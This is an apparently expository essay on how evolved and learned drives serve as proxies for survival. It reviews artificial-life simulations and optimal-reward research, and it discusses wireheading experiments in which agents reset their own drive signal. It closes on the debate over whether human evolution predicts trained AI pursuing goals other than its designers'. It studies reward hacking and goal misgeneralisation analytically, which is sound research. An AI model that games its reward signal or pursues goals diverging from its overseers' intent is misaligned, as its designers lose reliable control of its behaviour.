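The reward weight for movement became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two. The researchers had expected a negative weight, since an agent that dislikes effort saves energy. They suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns, which have eaten too little to learn much from food, although it may make an experienced forager waste energy.

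A reward for movement can easily outweigh food in this formula. An agent with a food weight of 4 and a movement weight of 1 earns 0.5 per step at a movement strength of 50, so eight steps of movement earn as much as a meal. The agent could still eat well, because an agent that keeps moving will run into food.

The results also depended on how hard food was to find. In a smaller world with the same supply of food, the food weight rose only slightly and the movement weight showed no clear trend, probably because almost any agent could eat enough. When the food supply kept moving from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

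The strangest result was that agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating poison, which lowered their energy. They could tell poison from food, and the reward for eating it had its own inherited weight. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that selection acts strongly on the most important reward, while the lesser ones vary. By a rough calculation, agents could eat poison and still gain energy. The world held up to three items of normal food for each item of poison. A normal item gave one unit of energy and a poisonous one removed at most 0.6, so an agent that ate everything in those proportions would gain at least 0.6 units per item on average.

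### Rewards that change from mother to child

Kanagawa and Doya's reward weights changed only by random mutation. In Bailey's *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2025), a mother's experience also changes the equivalent weights, called reward coefficients. The creatures, the Ents, eat plants and sometimes one another, and die of starvation, bites or old age. They inherit body traits from both parents, but their mother alone passes on the reward coefficients and a record of how much of each reward to expect by a given age.

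When an Ent gives birth, the simulation compares what she has earned from each activity with what she expected. Her child gets a higher coefficient for activities that earned more than expected and a lower one for those that earned less. By itself, this rule only strengthens whatever mothers happen to do. It favours survival because starving Ents rarely become mothers. The Ents all share one neural network, which keeps learning from everyone's rewards, so Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

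Bailey tested it with coins, which are useless to the Ents, but the starting coefficients, which he chose by hand, rewarded picking them up. When behaviour was fixed, a steady supply of 50 or more coins every ten seconds always wiped out the population, because the Ents spent their time on coins instead of eating and mating. He then raised the supply steadily past that level. The table shows how many populations survived.

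| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Body traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and body traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| All three | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With learning alone, populations lasted about 50% longer but still died out, because the Ents were learning to collect coins for a reward. When rewards could change, the reward coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 in the surviving populations, and the Ents left many coins on the ground. When Bailey made the coins nourishing, the coefficient rose to its upper limit of 1. When he made them mildly poisonous and slowly increased their number, it fell to 0.01, and nine of 12 populations survived. With a stronger poison and a faster increase, all 12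 died out before the rewards could adjust.

A fixed coefficient gave the Ents −1 for dying before their maximum age, so Bailey's statement that they managed this "without being explicitly encouraged to survive" is not quite right. The populations that died out had the same penalty, so it can't explain the differences in the table, and punishing death doesn't guarantee survival. Bailey points out that these populations would have earned more under the same rewards by collecting fewer coins and living longer, but the shared network didn't learn this before they collapsed.

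### When copying becomes exact

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a manuscript submitted to the journal *Artificial Life*, Hintze (2026) asked whether language models can evolve. Most of the experiments used tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. In the first set, a child model inherits a text from its parent. The parent writes out the text it has learned, sometimes with errors, and the environment uses the result to produce the child. These errors are the mutations, and most are lethal because a damaged text usually yields no working model.

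Hintze started one population of 100 models from a model that produced exact copies of itself only 5.5% of the time. Each model had the same total amount of compute for training itself and producing offspring. In the first three generations after the start, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. By generation 16, two mutations had spread through the whole population and raised the share of exact copies to 92%.

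Selection had lowered the mutation rate because lineages with fewer harmful mutations leave more working offspring. If mutations ruin 30% of one lineage's offspring, an otherwise identical lineage that copies itself exactly leaves 1.43 times as many working offspring per generation. After ten generations, it has 35 times as many descendants. Variation might have helped the first lineage later, but few of its members would be left by then.

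Parts of the text that had no effect on selection decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts that made no difference to its success. After 300 steps the lineage had survived, but 26 of the facts had changed, and the model answered only 84 of the 100 questions about them correctly.

In another design, models passed on their weights directly, with random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most died out as damage accumulated. Twelve populations survived by losing the step that changed the weights. For 20 generations, every child in these populations had exactly the same weights as its parent. They could keep copying themselves but could no longer adapt. When Hintze gave every exact copy a fitness of zero, all 80 populations tested died out.

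In living organisms, chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep the mutation rate above zero. A language model has no such minimum, so Hintze suggests that evolution in these replicators may limit itself.

None of these models built itself from nothing, because the environment supplied the computing and the training, and a large language model wrote the first texts. Larger models also take a lot of computing to reproduce in this way. When Hintze had a model with 0.6 billion parameters teach a child from scratch, the child kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that making 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card, and considers evolving a population of such models infeasible at present.

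### How much design is left in the world

Experimenters who write no reward still have to choose how much energy the agents use. Kanagawa and Doya tried several settings, ran ten populations with each, and counted how many died out within about a million steps.

| Cost of living, per step | Cost per unit of movement | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.00003 | 5 of 10 |
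| 0.001 | 0.00004 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.0015 | 0.00002 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.002 | 0.00002 | 9 of 10 |

They used the first row for their experiments. Making movement twice as draining would have left them with no populations to study, while their smaller world was so easy that the rewards hardly evolved. Bailey also found workable starting values by trial and error, and restarted the world whenever the population died out during the initial training. When such studies report that survival behaviour evolves readily, their findings come from worlds the researchers picked partly because populations last in them.

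The birth rule can matter just as much. In an earlier experiment, Hintze didn't give each model a budget and count only offspring that worked. He used a different stand-in for reproductive success, choosing the parents that needed the fewest resources to develop. A mutant that barely trained its model needed extremely few, so it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

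Choosing a world gives a designer less control over behaviour than writing a reward does. Schmidgall and Hays decided that an organism's life would end with the game, but they didn't ask for organisms that spare the last alien. To get a particular behaviour, they had to change the rules and see what evolved, as they did with the robot arm.

### Does anything in these worlds aim to survive?

These experiments show that behaviour that keeps a lineage going can evolve without an explicit aim of surviving. Ray's first program contained instructions for copying itself but none for avoiding the reaper. Schmidgall and Hays's Pong player lasts indefinitely by staying still, though they don't report testing whether it would move against a reprogrammed opponent.

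Kanagawa and Doya's agents give more direct evidence, because most populations evolved a positive reward for eating poison. If the agents had all valued survival itself and understood what threatened it, they should have agreed about poison. Bailey's populations did respond when coins became dangerous, but much of the change was in the coefficients that mothers passed on, and no individual Ent had to foresee that coins would starve it.

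Selection didn't always favour longer lives either. When body traits could evolve along with rewards and the coin supply rose slowly, the Ents became smaller and their average maximum lifespan fell from 200 seconds to 118. Yet these populations were the largest in any of Bailey's experiments, and by the end they were collecting nearly all the coins.

An observer can't easily infer an aim from an evolved reward. Bailey imagines a population whose reward for eating rises to the maximum while all its other rewards fall. The benefit might come from starving out a species that competes with it for space, even though food would seem to be all that mattered.

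These experiments don't rule out selection producing an explicit aim of surviving. Kanagawa and Doya's reward formula had terms only for eating and movement, so a direct reward for having plenty of energy could not evolve. The networks in their study and in Schmidgall and Hays's were small, and neither paper reports looking inside them for anything like a prediction of death. An explicit aim might be more useful to an agent that could predict many kinds of danger, including ones its ancestors never met, but neither study tested that.

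The agents also differ in what they can learn from death. Bailey's Ents share a network, so one Ent's early death can change how the others behave. In Kanagawa and Doya's world, every agent starts with a new network and cannot learn from its own death. Its ancestors' deaths can affect its behaviour only through the few reward weights it inherits.

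## Why do drives that serve survival come apart from it?

An agent can't learn from its own death, and its offspring come too late for it to learn from them which of its choices mattered. So it has to learn from more frequent signals, such as the taste of food or a battery reading. These signals are proxies for survival, and an agent may keep following them after they have stopped helping it survive.

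### Why learners need proxies

Suppose one habit, such as drinking before eating, raises a forager's chance of living long enough to reproduce from 50% to 51%. An observer who could see only which foragers reproduced would need to follow about 20,000 with the habit and 20,000 without it before the difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. A single forager could not detect so small an effect. But if the forager feels thirst, it can learn from one drink that water relieves its thirst.

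*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, compares learning from death to running a business whose owners find out only whether it goes bankrupt. They make millions or billions of decisions and get one bit of feedback on all of them. If the company fails, they can't tell whether to blame the accountant, the research budget or the city they chose for the headquarters.

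### A search for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of proxy as a search problem. Take an agent with a fixed way of learning, give it a candidate reward function, let it live in many randomly chosen environments, and record its average fitness. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average:

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in R}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

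Here $R$ is the set of candidate rewards and $P$ is the distribution of environments. The history $h$ is everything that happens to agent $A$ when it learns from reward $r$ in environment $E$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The agent never learns from $F$ directly. One of the candidates rewards fitness as it occurs, so the best candidate can't do worse than that one, and in the experiments it did much better.

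In one of them, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry, and a meal prevented hunger for one step. Drinking didn't raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a 10% chance on each step. The best of 3,240 reward functions subtracted 0.05 per step when the agent was both hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 when it was just hungry, and this difference acted as a drive to drink.

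Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but the penalty had to be close to 0.04. With some other rewards, agents went thirsty far less often but didn't eat enough. A drive can therefore harm an agent just by being too strong, even in the environment the researchers chose it for. Niekum later evolved reward functions for the same task in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) and found slightly better ones than the exhaustive search had.

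*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments. In the first, an agent moved around a grid with a box in each of two corners. A closed box always contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, however, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness.

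The researchers tried 54,000 rewards. In this version, the best one penalised the agent 0.05 for an ordinary hungry step but only 0.01 for a hungry step when it had just opened a box. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and by the time food appeared at step 10,000, it had learned where the boxes were and how to reach them. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning this then.

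That agent also tended to wait beside one box until it closed. The agent with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes. This is quicker because a box takes ten steps on average to close and the walk usually takes fewer. Some other rewards led the agent to keep both boxes open more of the time, but it didn't stop to eat.

The second experiment used a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only from the same square, and its model of the world did not record where it had recently looked. The candidate rewards combined a term for eating with a novelty term equal to $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place.

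| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty, with the best weights | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model predicted food in places where it had found food before. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating, although fitness depended only on the number of worms eaten.

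Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when it comes from a particular outcome, such as food, and intrinsic when the activity itself is rewarding, as play is. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates the two kinds of reward. Rewarded behaviours differ instead in how directly they lead to reproductive success. They place sex closer to that success than childhood play, but say that both only predict it. On this view, hunger and curiosity are both proxies for reproductive success, and they differ in degree.

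### Limited agents need different rewards

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a limited agent can achieve its designer's goal better with a reward that differs from that goal, because the right reward compensates for the agent's limits.

They tested this in the grid with the three corridors. The agent could now see the worm from anywhere, but they limited how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that could plan at least eight steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, and no reward did better than rewarding it only for worms. An agent that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. For agents between these limits, adding a reward for novelty helped a lot, because an agent too far from the worm to plan a route would otherwise wander. In some cases, an agent with the novelty reward did as well as one that lacked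 it but could plan two steps further.

Another experiment put a dark room in the middle of the grid, where two squares gave the agent the same sensor reading. When rewarded only for eating worms, the agent kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised the agent for being in places where its model made errors, so it took the longer route around the room and ate about six times as many worms. That was within 1% of the best result the researchers found for any agent that avoided the room. The same reward also worked well in a grid where a fan blew the agent off course.

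Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about human preferences. If people fully understood how the world works, wanting as many descendants as possible would lead to greater evolutionary success than valuing food and sex. Because they don't, valuing these intermediate steps works better.

A proxy's usefulness depends on the learner as well as the environment. A strong reward for novelty helps an agent that can plan only three steps ahead. If an engineer extended its planning to eight steps without changing the reward, the agent would have an unnecessary reason to wander away from worms it could now reach. Sorg and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a new reward for each planning depth.

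### When the cue stops being reliable

Suppose a forager inherits a liking for red fruit, and each one it eats earns it one point of reward. Where its ancestors lived, 90% of red fruit adds one unit of energy and the rest is rotten and costs 0.4 units. On average, a fruit is worth

$$0.9\times1-0.1\times0.4=0.86$$

units of energy, so selection favours the liking. The forager then moves to a valley where only 20% of the fruit is good, and the average becomes

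$$0.2\times1-0.8\times0.4=-0.12.$$

An agent rewarded for eating red fruit earns 100 points for a hundred fruits in either of two places, but it gains 86 units of energy in the first and loses 12 in the second. When less than about 29% of the red fruit is good, the agent loses energy on average by eating it, but the reward stays the same because it depends only on colour.

Learning makes the loss worse. If the forager gets better at finding red fruit and eats 200 in the valley instead of 100, it loses 24 units. It could learn to avoid the fruit if its reward depended on the energy it absorbed. But that feedback would come after digestion, and energy is also a proxy for survival, so a nourishing fruit that slowly damaged the liver would still earn a reward.

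Biologists call a situation like the valley an evolutionary trap. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes one in Australia, where male jewel beetles tried to mate with short beer bottles called stubbies. The paper suggests that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflecting off small bumps on it, which resembled reflections from a beetle's pitted surface. According to National Geographic's *Jewel Beetle's Misplaced Affection Has Deadly Consequences*, the females are larger than the males and can't fly. Where there was no litter, a flying male that landed on something large, shiny and the right colour would therefore usually find a female.

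KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes the field test. The researchers laid four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. Another male clung to its bottle while ants bit its genitals. The test involved only a few beetles and didn't measure how many offspring the population lost, but it shows that nothing in the males' response would make them give up.

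Hatchling sea turtles, for example, find the water partly by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon. On an unlit beach this is usually over the sea, but lamps behind the beach can draw them inland.

Electrical stimulation of the brain can reward an animal without giving it anything it needs from the outside world. Singh and colleagues mention that animals with no unmet needs will work enthusiastically for such stimulation, and hungry rats have sometimes chosen it over food. The word "wireheading", which comes from these experiments, means raising one's own reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track.

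### Two gaps

In all these cases, the drive no longer matches survival or reproduction. An agent can also learn to pursue something other than what its drive rewards. The robot that learned to head for the lamp instead of its charger did this, although its reward matched survival well. Moving the lamp around during training might have prevented this. A similar change wouldn't help the forager in the valley, which can starve even if it learns to pursue exactly what its drive rewards.

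The two gaps can partly cancel out. Suppose an engineer rewards a robot for a high reading on its battery gauge, and touching a loose wire would push the reading to full. During training the robot never touches the wire and learns to go to the charger, so it stays alive despite the flawed reward. If it later learns that touching the wire earns more reward, it may stop charging. Making an agent better at pursuing a flawed reward can therefore shorten its life.

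When an agent neglects itself, the problem may be in its reward or in what it has learned. An observer can tell which by comparing the reward the agent gets with the reward it could get. If the agent gets nearly as much as it could, the problem is in the reward. If a policy that kept it alive would also have got clearly more reward, the agent hasn't learned the behavior that the reward favors.

### A drive with a reset button

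In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what a learning agent does when it can relieve its drives by pressing a button. In a grid task called DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. A quick success earned nearly one point, and failure earned nothing.

The agent also had three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open or close a door. Each need started at 0.5, grew a little on every step and fell when the agent did the corresponding thing. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at $3\times0.5^2=0.75$, and the agent's reward for each step was the fall in the drive. Metoyer chose needs that matched stages of the task, so meeting them would normally bring the agent closer to the goal.

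In half the runs, an action that otherwise did nothing reset all three needs to zero. Every agent trained for two million steps with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The runs also varied in how fast the needs grew and whether PPO rescaled its estimates of how good each action was (advantage normalisation).

| Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
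|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All runs | | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

In a second task, with a key, a locked door and a ball, all 20 agents succeeded without the reset and none with it.

The agents failed even though the task offered more reward than the reset. The drive's rewards form a telescoping sum, like those described earlier, so they can't add up to more than the starting drive of 0.75, however often the agent presses the button. That is the most an agent can earn without reaching the goal. It could instead press the button once, collect the 0.75 and then go to the goal. If this took 18 steps altogether, the task reward would be about 0.97, worth 0.82 at a discount factor of 0.99, for a total of a little under 1.57. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task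 and found that the best route to the goal was worth at least 1.46 in every setting with a reset.

The trained DoorKey agents collected 93% to 96% of the 0.75 reward and almost no other reward. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Their choices were close to random. They pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing among its seven actions at random. Metoyer therefore thinks it safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper. The study calls the behaviour wireheading, but it doesn't show that an agent preferred the button to the goal.

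Metoyer proposed an explanation but didn't test it. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, so it would probably keep its needs low without learning anything. It would then mostly learn from the drive when to press, and these frequent small rewards could keep it from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training records fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, but of the 77 that went on to fail, only seven had begun to learn to reach it reliably.

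The button let the agents get relief without making progress on the task, so they could satisfy the drive without serving its purpose. But solving the task still earned more total reward, and the agents earned less than half of what was available. By the test above, most of the fault therefore lies in what they learned.

A drive the agent could reset was also worse than no drive. With slow growth and normalisation on, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey from the task reward alone. All 20 solved it when the drive was added, but only one did when there was also a button to reset the drive.

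A small penalty of 0.1 points per button press fixed the problem. All 20 agents solved the task, though they learned more slowly than agents without a button. With a penalty of 0.01 points, only three of 20 solved it. In a simplified version of the task, an ideal agent stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011 points. Metoyer didn't test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the penalty at which real training recovers is uncertain.

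Metoyer recorded predictions before each round of the main experiments, and nine of 23 hypotheses failed. One of the failed hypotheses was that at a charge of 0.1, 17 of 20 agents would keep pressing and only three would solve the task, but seven still pressed at least once per episode on average.

Other failed predictions concerned agents that had no button but repeatedly dropped and picked up the key to relieve one need. In DoorKey, with normalisation on and needs growing by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents did this. Metoyer expected about 12 of 20 to do it in the second task with faster growth, but none did by the end of training. Another hypothesis was that agents developed the habit because they hadn't yet found the goal. But ten of 20 agents that started in the goal's room early in training still developed it, compared with nine of 20 without this help.

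This single-author preprint covers one algorithm on two small grid tasks. Metoyer didn't vary how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour, which could matter a lot because the failed agents act almost at random. The calculation that solving a task yields more reward came after the experiments, and it assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. Outsiders can't verify when Metoyer recorded the predictions. Because of a bug, the drive ignored doors during the first episode in each copy of the environment.

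The agent couldn't die in these tasks, and its needs were unrelated to survival. An agent rewarded only for relief from hunger could fare worse. Suppose a robot had a button that permanently set its hunger signal to zero without charging the battery. Pressing it immediately would give the robot all the reward its drive could provide, and without a task reward, the robot would have no reason to charge. Its best policy would be to press the button and let the battery run down, unless the designer added a penalty for death that the button didn't cancel.

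### Can selection repair a bad drive?

A drive that makes animals neglect themselves should become rarer, because those animals should leave fewer offspring. Gwern describes this as learning on two levels. An inner process, such as an animal's brain, learns quickly from signals that may be misleading. An outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, is slow and wasteful but depends on actual outcomes. For example, a forager may earn a lot of reward by eating rotten fruit, but it still dies if the fruit doesn't keep it from starving.

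This helps explain why animals' drives work as well as they do. Such a correction occurred in Bailey's simulated populations, whose reward for useless coins fell. But Gwern also calls learning this way "horrifically expensive & slow", and we can use the replicator equation to estimate how inefficient it is.

Suppose one forager in 1,000 is born without the liking for red fruit, and its descendants inherit the difference. The others have an extra death rate of $s$ per generation. If $x$ is the share of foragers without the liking, then $dx/dt=s\,x(1-x)$. In a population that stays at $N$ foragers, the fruit causes $sN(1-x)$ extra deaths per generation, and the total is

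$$\int sN(1-x)\,dt=N\int\frac{dx}{x}=N\ln\frac{x_{\text{end}}}{x_{\text{start}}}.$$

For the share of foragers without the liking to rise from 0.1% to 99%, extra deaths must total about 6.9 times the population, or 6,900 in a population of 1,000. This total doesn't depend on how harmful the liking is, but the speed of the change does. The change takes about 230 generations if the extra death rate is 5% per generation, and about 23 if it is 50%.

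The calculation assumes that births replace the dead. If they can't, the population shrinks and may die out first, as Bailey's populations did when a strong poison increased too quickly. The calculation also assumes that some foragers already lack the liking, since selection alone can't produce a new type.

Simulation can avoid these deaths, but it takes a lot of computing. For the grid with the boxes, Singh and colleagues averaged each of 54,000 rewards over 200 environments, so choosing one reward took at least 10.8 million simulated lives. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that such an exhaustive search doesn't scale to larger problems. Researchers have since developed methods that adjust the reward gradually instead of trying every candidate.

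Selection can also fail to remove a bad drive when other behaviour makes up for it. Ackley and Littman attribute the eventual extinction of one long-lived population partly to what they call shielding, in which one inherited part of an agent works well enough to hide faults in another. For example, a liking for rotten fruit could spread by chance among foragers born with a reflex to spit it out, and do no harm until the reflex failed.

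Death doesn't lead to improvement unless the survivors pass on what made them different. Gwern points out that companies vary and go bankrupt but can't reliably copy themselves, so an unusually good company doesn't give rise to an industry of similar ones. Similarly, when a lone robot with a bad drive breaks down, no better version replaces it.

If a workshop does copy its robots, the result depends on how it chooses which to copy. Copying the robots still running after a year would favour those that really charge their batteries. But if the engineers choose by battery gauge, they will also copy the robots that have found the loose wire.

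## Does evolution's record with humans tell us what trained AI will want?

Natural selection favoured people whose genes spread, yet many people use contraception and have fewer children than they could raise. Some writers on AI safety take this as a warning that training an AI system on a score may produce one that pursues something other than that score.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. A base optimizer is a process that searches for a program that scores well, as gradient descent does when it trains a network. Sometimes the program it finds is a mesa-optimizer, which searches for actions that serve its own objective. In the paper's example, evolution is the base optimizer and brains are the mesa-optimizers. A brain's objective has to promote reproduction in the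 environment where selection took place, but it can differ from reproductive success and lead to different behaviour in other environments.

The more modest of two claims in Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) is that people don't try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness and often give some of it up for other things. A fitness maximiser would trade the enjoyment of beautiful scenery for mechanical reasoning that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food, but Soares would refuse. He also expects that most parents would still love their children if the children moved into bodies without DNA.

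The stronger claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares argues that a capable system would make any mismatch larger, because similar objectives can have very different best outcomes. For example, a forager who wants sweetness might pick the same berry as one who needs nourishment, but in a shop the two would choose different foods.

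Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, they use it to argue against the intuition that selecting AIs for friendly responses will produce friendly AIs. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, says that gradient descent and natural selection both blindly adjust inner parameters to get a required outward behaviour. As its title suggests, the book's supporters don't claim the two processes are the same.

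### What was selection selecting for?

Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, disputes the premise that evolution optimised people for fitness. He argues that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. Suppose a breeder likes pale moths and lets more of them breed. In Sotala's example, each copy of the gene variant for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, compared with 32.5 for the dark variant. The pale variant is fitter, but it would be odd to say the breeder was aiming for fitness instead of paleness.

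The traits that natural selection favours also change over time. English peppered moths became darker when soot blackened the cities and paler again when the air cleared. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can displace their rivals, but once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that stop making it spread. Later the antidote becomes wasteful too, and once bacteria stop making it, a new toxin producer can start the cycle again. By contrast, a developer who trains an image classifier rewards the same thing throughout. Sotala therefore expects an AI trained to care about human values to resemble people, who were selected to care about their children and mostly still do.

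A commenter called leogao replied that these traits aren't chosen at random. Dark moths spread because they survived and reproduced better, so survival and reproduction are a better description of what selection favoured than a list of colours. He added that a program learning Go against other programs also faces changing demands, because tactics that beat weak opponents stop working as the opponents improve. Sotala answered that such a program is still rewarded for winning, whereas selection on the bacteria reverses completely.

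Sotala is right that "optimised for fitness" is imprecise, since selection can lower a population's mean fitness. But the modest claim depends on only two facts: selection favoured certain drives because of their effects on reproduction, and people pursue what those drives reward whether or not it helps them reproduce.

### Is contraception a good example?

Sotala disputes the usual version of the argument, in which sex led to children until contraception broke the link. He says people limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide and neglect. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. Fieldworkers among the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Farming families, who could put children to work, tended to be larger.

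A desire for sex was therefore never enough, and people also had to want to keep and care for children. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. He suggests that evolution gave people many desires and a way of weighing them according to their circumstances, and that this weighing still works as it always did.

A small family can also be good for fitness. If a forager could raise either three children with an 80% chance of survival each or four with a 50% chance, she would do better with three, because she could expect 2.4 survivors instead of 2. So the number of children alone doesn't show that her drives have failed. A better example of failure is a couple who could safely raise five children and choose to have one. As leogao points out, the argument requires only that the old drives now lead to fewer descendants, not that a new drive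 has appeared.

### A genome is not a trained network

Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, objects that evolution and AI training change different things. AI training adjusts the network itself at every step, while evolution changes genomes, which specify a brain that learns and the signals it learns from. Most of what the brain learns over its lifetime disappears when it dies. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes one step.

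Pope describes ancient and modern humans as the results of separate training runs, because each baby starts learning afresh. On this view, modern people did not finish their training in the ancestral environment and then meet a new one. The usual worry about AI, by contrast, is that a single system trained in one setting will behave differently in another.

Given Pope's distinction, the human record mainly illustrates one of the two gaps described earlier, the one between reproductive success and what human drives reward. People learn to pursue much of what their drives reward, but those rewards no longer match reproductive success as well as they did. A comparable mistake in AI would be to write a reward that suited one environment and then use it to train new systems in another. Contraception is much weaker evidence about whether a network will learn something other than what its reward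 favours.

Pope goes further and concludes that forecasts of AI development shouldn't use evolution even as an illustration. He imagines a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing from this because they don't use landmines. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because two cases rarely share the same mechanism. According to a reply to Mowshowitz, the carmaker example was meant to show that two similar-looking cases can have completely different causes.

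Evolution and AI training shape agents differently, which is a good reason not to estimate the probability of an AI failure from human history. But humans are still a counterexample to the claim that selecting agents for a result always produces agents that want that result.

### A designer who comes back after 100,000 years

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and offers a different comparison. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them brains that learn, and drives such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tested the design in Africa, adjusted it, and left. Ev corresponds to an AI's programmers, and a human lifetime corresponds to the AI's training.

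When Ev returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Hardly anyone bids their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, as they might if they valued genetic fitness for its own sake. Nobody valued it that way in the test environment either, but their drives led to roughly the right behaviour there.

Byrnes attributes the change to people's combined abilities to produce new ideas, judge which ones work and build on the results. People used these abilities to create surroundings that Ev had never tested. An AI with all three might likewise create surroundings that its programmers had never tested.

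The story avoids Pope's objection that evolution learns much more slowly than a brain, because Ev designs the drives directly. But the story still relies on the same human history, so it isn't a second piece of evidence. Ev is also an unusually careless designer, and Byrnes accepts that programmers could test their systems, look inside them and correct them as they run. He doubts that testing beforehand could give high confidence, but says that supervision would make a bigger difference.

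Another reason Soares and Yudkowsky expect trouble when an AI enters new situations is that its abilities may carry over better than its goals. This is part of what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", a leap in an AI's ability that its good behaviour fails to keep up with. In a passage Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs get corrected because plans based on them fail. A goal that matched the designer's wishes in training but differs from them elsewhere gets no such correction, because plans for achieving it can still succeed.

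As Byrnes summarises them, Pope and Beren Millidge argue the opposite, that it is often easier to know what people want than how to bring it about. Someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one, so an AI that had learned human preferences could apply them to inventions far beyond its present abilities. The two arguments are compatible, because Yudkowsky's concerns whether training instils the right goal and theirs concerns how widely an AI can apply that goal once it has it.

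### Reward is not the optimization target

Many writers on reinforcement learning assume that a trained agent will want reward. Critics reply that "reward is not the optimization target", a saying Byrnes repeats. For example, he doesn't want to take cocaine, although he would find it rewarding.

The saying is based on what reward does during training. Suppose an engineer presses a button to reward a robot each time it docks at its charger. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the docking, such as "if the charger is on the left, turn left". If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press doesn't strengthen any desire for button presses. Later the robot may work out that it could press the button itself. It would judge that plan by the aims it already had. If it wanted to reach the charger, it might avoid pressing the button because doing so would train it to press buttons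 instead.

Selecting agents for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that want fitness. Training selects equally for agents that want anything that always accompanies reward during training, such as the lamp over the robot's charger.

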